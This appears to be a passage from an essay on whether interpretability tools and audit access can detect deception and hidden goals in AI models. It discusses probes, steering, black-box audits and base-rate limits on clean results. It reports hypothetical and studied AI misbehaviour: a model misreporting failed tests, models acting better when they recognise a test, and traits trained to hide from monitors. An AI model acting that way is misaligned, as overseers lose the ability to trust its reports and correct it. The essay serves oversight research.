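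A log like this has to distinguish a thought's subject from the model's attitude to it, and most current methods don't. If components for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Identifying the whole proposition still leaves the attitude unclear, because a model that represents a bank refusing loans to some group might believe that this happens, want it to happen, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Probes work best for something like belief, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent information about what the goals are. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts. A chain of thought comes in whole sentences, but it can be incomplete or misstate the model's reasons.

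To infer thoughts from computational facts, an assessor also needs a theory of what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers describes two main kinds of theory. According to information theories, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, as a neuron may represent edges because it fires when edges are present. Probes rely on this idea. According to use theories, a state represents whatever its effects are directed at. Steering relies on this idea, since researchers change a state and watch what the model then does. Many philosophers think neither idea is enough alone. Information theories work poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use theories often leave several interpretations open.

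The environment may matter as well, because most of the popular theories hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Suppose two copies of the software model have identical activations while they delete a folder, but one is in a test with invented files and the other is deleting a customer's only copy of its accounts. The same internal state would concern different files, and only the second deletion would do harm. Chalmers suggests either adding facts about the surroundings to the interpretation or settling for the part of a thought that depends only on the system's internal states.

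Chalmers thinks complete access leaves the problem open mainly because people lack a theory, and he sees no proof that they can't find one. He thinks partial theories, for some systems and some attitudes, are likely, and that AI models will be a good place to test them. Nobody has anything close to a complete theory yet, and he expects the work to take decades.

### Whether a model has beliefs to detect

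A lie detector assumes that the speaker believes something other than what he says. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined this assumption in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024). They tested two methods that use a model's activations to tell whether it takes a statement to be true, and found that both failed after simple changes to the statements, such as adding "not". They also argued that if most of the true statements in the training examples are widely accepted, a probe may learn to detect acceptance instead of truth, and its score would not show the difference.

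Levinstein and Herrmann leave open the possibility that language models have beliefs. They argue that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict words, just as it is a good way for an animal to survive. This is their reply to the common argument that a model has no need to track the truth because it only predicts the next word. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model keeps track of the truth.

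Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by using looser notions of goals and representations. In this sense, a thermostat has the goal of reaching a certain temperature and represents the current one, but it need not have a mind. An assessor could similarly ask whether a model has an internal record that two tests failed, and whether that record influences its report, without deciding whether the record counts as a belief.

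That still leaves cases in which a model has no settled view. Chalmers notes that on many questions a model's answer changes with the wording of the prompt, which suggests it makes different judgements at different times. If the software model judges that the tests passed when a user sounds confident, but that they failed when the user sounds worried, there may be no fixed belief for its report to contradict. The problem is rarer with people, since someone accused of a burglary normally knows whether he did it.

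### Testing an interpretation

More hopeful researchers answer many of these arguments by pointing out that they can test an interpretation. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, a board game with black and white tiles, and trained probes to identify from its activations which tiles were on which squares. The probes alone might have shown only a correlation. But when researchers changed the activations to represent a white tile on a square instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of the board.

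Such tests can also expose a weak interpretation. In another experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's advice to tourists was then to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit changed more than a single phrase. But when researchers had the model finish a sentence about a tower in Rome, its completion didn't mention the Eiffel Tower. The edit seems to have changed the model's responses to some wordings, not a general belief about where the tower is.

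A developer doesn't have to choose between two explanations that give the same forecasts in every situation she cares about. Méloux and colleagues consider this practical attitude reasonable. *The Dead Salmons* goes further and recommends that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, then report every explanation that fits, with its uncertainty. When the remaining explanations disagree about something important, researchers should run an experiment to distinguish between them.

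Full access makes that experiment easy to run. The assessor who can't tell whether the software model misreports long jobs or unchecked ones can give it a long job that someone will check, a thousand times if necessary. This is a strong reply to the argument from several explanations. To predict what an agent will do, an assessor needs an account of its mechanism that still holds when she varies the circumstances, even if other accounts also fit. But she has to think of the right circumstance to vary. If both of her explanations were wrong and the model misreported only on Fridays, she would never run the deciding experiment.

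### Comparing access with behavioural testing

Critics of interpretability often compare it with perfect knowledge of a model, but a developer's real alternative is to test the model's behaviour. Poldrack similarly notes that reverse inference from behaviour has the same weakness as reverse inference from brain activity. A slow answer, for example, may come from doubt, tiredness or an attempt to invent something. Assessors who use only a model's replies still have to infer what produced them, and they have less evidence than assessors who can also examine its internals.

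Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than a model's outputs. Some of the uses they propose for greater access require little interpretation, because the result is behaviour that anyone can read. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the probability of a harmful answer, and so find weaknesses that would take far longer to discover by trial and error. An auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear.

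*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and asks where auditors need more. Black-box tests don't depend on how a model works, carry fewer risks than handing over the weights, and show how the system itself behaves. The paper claims that the results of these tests are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That is true for the inputs auditors try, but doubtful if the model recognises a test and behaves better because of it. When Anthropic suppressed that recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which required access to the model's internals, the model behaved worse in some tests.

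As with brain scans, the question is therefore whether access adds anything to an assessment made without it. In the experiments with planted traits, methods that used only the model's text often did better than methods that used its internals. This is a reason to doubt current tools for reading activations, but it is a weaker objection to access in general, because auditors can also use access to find inputs and to change the model.

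### Doubts and hopes about reliability

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on interpreting models from their internals, published his doubts in a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doesn't expect current lines of research, whether interpretability or anything else, to produce highly reliable ways of checking that a superintelligent system is safe. He still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing as one safeguard among several, but he rejects the idea that it is the only reliable way to detect deception. He thinks that idea often comes from holding black-box methods to an unfairly strict standard.

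Chalmers's strongest argument is that an assessor who finds nothing can't tell whether there was nothing to find. By contrast, an assessor who finds a component that makes a model deceive, and shows that removing it stops the deception, has learned something definite. The tools certainly miss things. Chalmers notes that the sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had millions of components, but that only just over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have one of their own. If the tools can miss a model's knowledge of a borough, they can also miss a plan.

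A clean result is less reassuring the more often the method misses hidden goals. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and a method finds it 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the model has a hidden goal falls from 10% to about 2%, which is useful but far from proof. To bring the probability down to one in 10,000, the method would have to miss fewer than one hidden goal in a thousand, and researchers would need thousands of model organisms to show that it did. The largest comparison of auditing tools so far used 56 model organisms. Training can also make a trait less visible to human monitors without removing it.

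In an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Nanda no longer hoped to work out a model's complete mechanism. In Wiblin's summary, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people manage, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. In December, Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team now prefers work it can check on today's models. One of his examples was Anthropic's research on test recognition in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

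Amodei is more hopeful, as his comparison with an MRI scan suggests. He argues that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, instead of discovering each one by trial and error. It might also show what dangerous knowledge a model has. He adds that banks and other businesses where a few mistakes could be very harmful avoid AI partly because nobody can set firm limits on its behaviour.

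The best results of 2026 give some support to this optimism. Hollinsworth and colleagues showed that a much larger training set can fix many of the failures of earlier deception probes, and Anthropic's researchers used internal evidence to argue that Claude Mythos 5 knew it was breaking rules. These results greatly improve detection, but Nanda's argument about clean results still applies. On models with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe still gave some honest denials higher deception scores than false ones. A developer could use such a probe to choose which models to investigate further, but a clean result would not be enough to justify releasing a model.
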